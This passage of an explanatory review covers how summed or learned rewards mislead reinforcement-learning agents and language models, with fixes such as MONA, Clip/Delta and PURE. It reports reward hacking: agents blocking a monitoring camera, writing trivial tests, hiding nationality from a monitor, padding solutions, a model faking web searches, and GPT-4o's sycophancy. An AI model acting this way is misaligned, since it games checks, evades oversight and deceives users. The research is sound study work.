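|---|---|
| No discounting, average reward | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 |

If the learned reward is the full value function, though, the agent leaves only when its discount factor is below about 0.06, so low that it gives almost no weight to future rewards.

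According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties make an environment vulnerable:

- The agent can't often visit the states with high reward.
- There are states with high value that the agent can visit often, although their reward is well below average.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Real therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then longer. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, the AI might keep setting one-minute exercises, because a cured patient would need no more sessions. Marklund and colleagues admit that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but they think another intermediate goal might then cause the same problem.

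The main theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The Atari agents are their only examples of trained systems with learned rewards, and the cause in Montezuma's Revenge is uncertain. The three-state example shows that a small confusion can be disastrous, but not how often it is.

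### Scoring each action against the best one

Human feedback is less dangerous if it measures *advantage* instead of value. An action's advantage measures how much worse it is than the best action available in the same state, so the best action scores 0 and worse actions score below 0. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal scores −1.19 per step and moving on scores 0. The sum of these scores can't exceed 0, even if the agent repeats a loop, and it equals 0 only if the agent always chooses the best action.

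Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policies for any discount factor. They point out that this amounts to potential-based shaping with each state's true value as its potential.

They also argue that people naturally compare clips by advantage. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips each show two steps, one with the agent heading for the goal and the other with it heading away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so a model that assumes people add up rewards predicts that they are equally likely to choose either clip, but most people would prefer the one where the agent heads for the goal. If people choose this way, the usual algorithm is learning an approximate advantage function without its users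 realising it, which may explain why it works so well.

The approximation can bring the loops back. The clips in each pair are equally long, so adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't affect any comparison, and the data can't determine that number. If the best actions score slightly above 0, the effect is like a constant bonus in a handwritten reward, and the agent may avoid finishing. If they score slightly below 0, the effect is like a constant penalty, and the agent may look for the quickest exit.

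Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs across 90 small gridworlds, with simulated preferences based on advantage. For each learned function, they compared choosing the highest-scoring action with treating the scores as rewards and maximising their sum. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. Knox and colleagues had predicted that an agent maximising the sum would avoid ending the episode if some loop had a positive total, and would seek an ending if every loop had a negative total. The differences matched this prediction in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both methods did nearly as well as possible.

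A partial fix is to include clips that continue after the episode has ended, with the agent staying in the end state and earning 0. This gives the algorithm a fixed point for comparison. In the experiments, it moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0 but not all the way. Knox and colleagues think it is better to choose the action with the highest score than to add the scores up.

### Far-sighted approval for a short-sighted agent

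Choosing the highest-scoring action is equivalent to setting γ to 0, as Knox and Stone recommended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method for training agents whose plans people may not understand. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task. To reinforce an action, training uses only this approval and any immediate reward, not rewards from later steps.

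The three-state example shows why this could work even when the overseer's approval is pure value. At the instrumental goal, staying leads to a state with a value of 18.6 and moving on leads to one with a value of 19.8, so an agent that looks one step ahead moves on. An agent that added up the same numbers would stay and collect 18.6 on every step. The short-sighted agent still depends on the overseer to rank the two states correctly, and it would stay too if the overseer underrated the terminal goal by more than 1.2.

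Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The agent can still benefit from influencing the approval for that action, for instance by making a bad step look good to the overseer. They compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tests, giving both methods the same feedback.

In a gridworld, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An ordinary agent that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole. Without discounting, this plan earns more than pushing in one box if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

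A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward when the tests were correct and when the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used each rewrite to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision in the invented data. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality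 did not affect the model's performance.

Only the camera test involves collecting the same reward repeatedly. In the other two, the agent uses one step to increase the reward for the next. The camera test is also fairly easy for MONA, because Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved well. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task, which made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which the agent did the task well without cheating.

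The overseer also has to reward an action based on its predicted results rather than what actually happens. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for each rewrite on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Ibarz and colleagues' remedy of watching the agent and correcting the reward is compatible with MONA only if the corrections don't credit the agent for later results.

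MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, that baffled top players until they understood its purpose after the game. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns stored answers. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring and did not recommend MONA. They see it as a method for systems so capable that people can no longer rely on noticing when something has gone wrong.

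## Small rewards in the training of language models

Developers can train a language model to solve maths problems by giving it a single reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like the robot in Sutton and Barto's maze, a model that rarely finds the answer learns little from this, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way.

### Where the small rewards come from

A model usually works through a hard problem in steps, and developers can treat each step as one action. A *process reward model*, typically a second language model, learns from labelled examples to score every step. Labelling by hand is expensive, so Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) automated it in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They had a language model finish each partial solution eight times. If any attempt reached the correct answer, they labelled the last step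 of the partial solution as correct.

This label describes the prospects of the whole solution, so it is closer to a value than to a reward. Adding up these scores repeats the mistake Marklund and colleagues describe, of rewarding a state for what it leads to. A step that only restates the problem doesn't harm the solution's prospects, so it can score well each time the model repeats it.

Agents that use tools can also gain or lose small amounts of reward for each action. Chen and colleagues train an agent that looks through a series of images, reads them with tools and stores what it finds. The agent gains reward when a search returns a record it needs, and loses a little for a failed tool call or an action in the wrong format. Some developers subtract a constant from the reward for every step to discourage long answers.

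In a chat product, developers usually rate the response as a whole, but the rating combines many signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of them, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves after training.

### Solutions padded with easy steps

Gao and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems. They gave it 5 points for a correct answer and added a score of at most 1 for each step. Six extra steps that score 0.9 each add 5.4 points, more than the model loses by getting the answer wrong. The answer can still seem to dominate, because it is worth at least five times as much as any single step.

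During training, the solutions grew longer and the number of steps rose sharply. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its solution began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and ended with steps that contained only an emoji or a single word. The solution earned a return of 146.42. Even if 5 of those points came from a correct answer, it must have had at least 142 steps.

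Some of the last steps scored only 0.12 or 0.13, close to the worst possible mark, but each still added to the total, so the model did better to write another useless step than to stop. (Training also included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but this didn't prevent the padding.)

### Capping the scores or paying differences

Gao and colleagues propose two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0, so a good step gets no reward and a bad one is penalized. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for the answer.

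Suppose a solution has four steps, the third of which is hard, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The table compares it with a padded version, which repeats the first step ten more times, and with a response that stops after two easy steps scoring 0.9 each. The table leaves out the reward for the answer, and the threshold for Clip is 0.8. The last row shows a later proposal, which uses only the lowest score.

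| How the scores combine | Four steps | Padded | Two easy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Clip | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Padding nearly quadruples the sum of the step scores. It also raises the average, because the repeated step scores higher than the hard one. Gao and colleagues found something similar when they tested artificial solutions with added repetition. The repetitive version could still score higher after dividing by length or subtracting a constant per step. For instance, if a filler step scores 0.9, subtracting 0.5 per step means each filler step still adds 0.4 to the total.

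Clip, Delta and the minimum remove the gain from padding in this example, but none of them gives the model an incentive to attempt the hard step. Under Clip and the minimum, the model gets more reward if it avoids that step. The incentive to attempt it has to come from the reward for a correct answer.

Delta rewards a fall in the score, whereas the potential-based rewards described earlier reward a rise. In the example, the second step earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 because the step after it is worse. This makes sense because the algorithm credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. From the second step, the rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.8, the step's own score. Later step scores cancel out, so each step except the last gets credit for its own score plus the final answer. This is much like setting γ to 0 for the step scores while keeping a long horizon for the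 answer.

The next table gives the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when it always chose the most likely next word.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Answer plus sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Answer plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Answer plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Answer plus Clip and Delta together | 31.4% |

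The figure for the plain sum comes from the end of the first pass through the training data, because performance got much worse later. The others come from the end of training, after five passes. The repairs clearly prevent the collapse, but it is less clear whether the repaired step scores are worth having. With both repairs, the model did only 0.9 points better than with the answer reward alone, and there is only one figure per reward in this comparison, with no range across training runs. When the model chose its words at random in proportion to their probability, the gain was 1.2 points.

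### Judging a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame this kind of reward hacking on adding up the small rewards. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward instead of the sum. They point out that developers already use the lowest reward to pick the best of several solutions from a finished model, because one wrong step can ruin a solution.

In the four-step example, the lowest score is 0.6. PURE credits this amount to the third step and the two steps that led to it. The fourth step gets no credit because it can't change the minimum. The total stays within the range of a single score, however many steps the model writes.

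In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that gives most of the weight to low scores. With the setting Cheng and colleagues used in training, the four-step solution gets about 0.65 and the padded one about 0.72. Padding therefore still increases the total slightly, but no number of repetitions can raise it above 0.9.

One of the paper's training examples shows how summing step rewards goes wrong. The language model wrote three steps of thinking and then six steps of solution, several of them incorrect. The process reward model gave the thinking steps a total of 2.71 points and the solution steps −0.17. The language model would have scored higher by stopping after the thinking, and training on the sum taught it to do that. When credit was based on the approximate minimum instead of the sum, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first incorrect step got the lowest.

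Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods on models already trained on a large amount of mathematics. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. The sum failed even when the model also received a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the best results for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

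| Reward | Average on five tests | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Minimum step score only | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Minimum step score, plus answers on a tenth of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Nearly all of the combined reward's apparent lead comes from one competition test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 percent and each of the others scored 60 percent. On the other four tests, the three rewards produced similar averages. (The reported average of 49.3 percent for the minimum alone seems to be an error, since its five scores average 48.3.) Faster training is the more convincing benefit, as training with step scores took about 30 percent as many steps as training with correct answers only to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

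Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every experiment that used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to give responses such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, this happened at training step 270. They attribute it to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more steps will follow, and so gives a harmless opening a high score. The minimum probably makes this worse, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a response with a single polite step has only one chance to get a low score.

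They also accidentally caused the opposite of padding. To judge whether a response was better than usual, the algorithm subtracted, at every step, the average score per step of other responses to the same problem. Suppose that average is 0.16 and two responses each earn 0.65. A response with four steps loses 0.64, while a response with one step loses only 0.16. The subtraction worked like the step penalty in the earlier racing example, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the same amount for each token (a word or part of a word), so that splitting the text into more steps made no difference.

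Step scores may also fail without being exploited. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes trying many ways of dividing solutions into steps, scoring the steps and combining those scores with the reward for the answer. None helped at any of three model sizes or on either of two problem sets. Scores that seemed plausible for linear algebra also differed substantially from those that suited logic.

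### Paying an agent for progress or for position

Chen and colleagues compared rewards for net and accumulated progress on the visual agent described above. A program divides each task into subgoals and tracks the share that the agent has completed with valid evidence. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in this share in their system, ViStep-RL, and the current share in the comparison version.

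Both versions started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and had the same training budget. An episode counted as a *strict completion* only if the agent gave the right answer and had valid evidence for every subgoal.

| Progress reward | Strict completion, 500 episodes | Strict completion, 200 new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated progress | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Net progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |

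Net progress beat accumulated progress by 3.2 points, or 16 episodes out of 500. The 95 percent interval for this difference runs from 1.0 to 5.6 points (p = 0.0113), so it is fairly likely that these two trained models differ on tasks of this kind. But the interval accounts only for the choice of episodes. Two models trained on the *same* reward can also differ by a few points because of random variation in training, and Chen and colleagues state only one random seed for their main runs. Net progress also did better on the new episodes, with 31 completions against 24, but these episodes test the same two models.

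The comparison with no progress reward is weaker still. Over the 500 episodes, the agent rewarded for net progress completed ten more than the agent with no progress reward, and the agent rewarded for accumulated progress completed six fewer. Chen and colleagues give no interval for either difference. The agent with no progress reward also completed a larger share of its subgoals than the agent rewarded for net progress (54.1 against 51.8 percent). Better evidence that rewarding net progress helps comes from a larger model with 7 billion parameters, which completed 60.0 percent of 200 episodes with the progress reward and 53.5 percent with a reward for the final answer alone.

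The comparison is also a less direct test of adding up rewards than it seems. In the earlier example, accumulated progress favoured the agent that waited by giving it a higher total reward for the episode. But Chen and colleagues' training method weights each action by its immediate reward, partly in comparison with similar actions, and uses the total only to decide which groups of episodes to learn from.

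Suppose the agent has completed half its subgoals and takes an action that achieves nothing. Under net progress, the action gets a reward of 0 and has no effect on training. Accumulated progress rewards it with 0.5, so training can make the useless action more likely. An average task has about 11 subgoals, so each is worth about 0.09, and a mistake loses that amount. If that deduction also applied to the accumulated version, a failed tool call at the halfway point would still have earned about 0.41. Accumulated progress may therefore have caused harm by rewarding individual bad actions, even before the rewards were summed.

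Chen and colleagues cite two other 2026 systems that score an agent's intermediate actions. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* scores them with programs that can check the task, and *PerceptRL* rewards agents for inspecting images accurately. Chen and colleagues don't compare ViStep-RL with either, so it remains unclear how much the choice between net and accumulated progress matters outside ViStep-RL.

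### A small reward beside a stalled one

A model may also pursue a small reward that it can collect only once per response. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts that had to satisfy rules, such as using no commas. The company added a reward for including an unrelated word, such as "silver", without mentioning this reward in the prompt. The total reward was a weighted sum of the rewards for following the rules and for including the word.

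How quickly the model learned to insert "silver" depended on more than the reward weights. When it had to satisfy every rule to earn the main reward, it almost never succeeded, and half its responses contained "silver" after 38 training steps. When only the easiest rule counted, it always succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half its responses after 47 steps. With seven rules and partial credit, it could keep improving at the real task, and "silver" took 77 steps to reach that level.

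This happens because the algorithm compares responses to the same prompt. If every response earns the same main reward, the comparison depends entirely on the hidden reward, however small its weight. A term's influence depends on how much it varies, as in the earlier example of standardised speed and safety rewards.

Prime Intellect also tried forbidding the letter "v". This encouraged the use of "silver", even though it contains a "v", because many ordinary words do too and the main reward became harder to improve. Rare words could also become common. In a separate story-writing test, the word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16 percent of responses before training and 47.7 percent after 100 steps. These results come from very small models and an artificial reward, and differences of a few steps may be noise. But they suggest that developers should recheck small bonuses for format or style once a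 model has mastered its main task, or if it makes no progress on it.

### Cheating that adding up does not explain

Suppose a model earns 1 point at the end if its program passes all the tests, and it writes a program that recognises the tests and returns stored answers. This is reward hacking, but the model collects only one reward, and the developer knew exactly how large it would be. The developer needs better tests, since changing the discount factor or capping the total would not help.

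A useful test is whether the model would still misbehave if it could collect each reward only once. Padding would no longer be worthwhile, but the stored answers would earn just as much as before. The "Thank you." responses would also persist, because one step with a wrongly high score is enough to produce them.

Repetitive text can also have causes other than padding for step scores. In another run by Cheng and colleagues, training collapsed within five steps after the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. They attribute the collapse to these false successes, each of which earned one point for its answer. They tried giving such responses 0, but the model then produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

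### A browser used as a calculator

OpenAI traced a fault in GPT-5.1, one of the models in ChatGPT, to a small reward for tool use. The company says a training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to open the browser to do arithmetic, then behaved as if it had searched the web. OpenAI says this made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as a new form of reward hacking. OpenAI tracks it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" in the system card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

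OpenAI has measured how often the later model, GPT-5.4, does this. Williams and colleagues had a language model grade ChatGPT conversations, and it flagged calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, or about one in 2,800. They had forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 from a simulation based on older conversations. They attribute most of the error to differences between conditions in the simulation and in the real product. The rates depend on the grader, which can make mistakes.

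OpenAI's own diagnosis of the cause is plausible, because a reward for opening the browser would encourage a model to open it even when there was nothing to look up. But in its explanation, OpenAI doesn't compare the model with one trained without the bug. It also doesn't say how large the reward was or whether the model could collect it several times in one response. If it could, the rewards for trivial calls would have added up, like those for padded steps. If it could collect the reward only once, the problem was simply that the reward counted a calculation as a search. Even a tiny reward could then have caused the behaviour, as long as an unnecessary call carried no penalty.

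### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI tested several changes separately and then combined them. The changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, each change "had looked beneficial individually", but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

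As an invented example, suppose the main signal rates a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and three new signals each rate the flattering answer 0.12 points higher. Adding only one of the new signals leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.18, but adding all three puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.06. Testing each signal separately would not reveal this reversal. In the real case, not all the changes were reward signals, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the weights.

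Here the sum is over the terms in one rating, not over time, so the mistake is more like the wrong weights in the earlier driving examples than the boat's endless circling. Time still matters, because a user who presses thumbs-up is judging one answer and may not know yet whether the advice was any good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

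This explanation is also only a diagnosis. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment", qualifies the claim about the main signal with "we believe", and reports no experiment in which it removed the thumbs-up signal and measured sycophancy again. Before the release, results on its standard evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.
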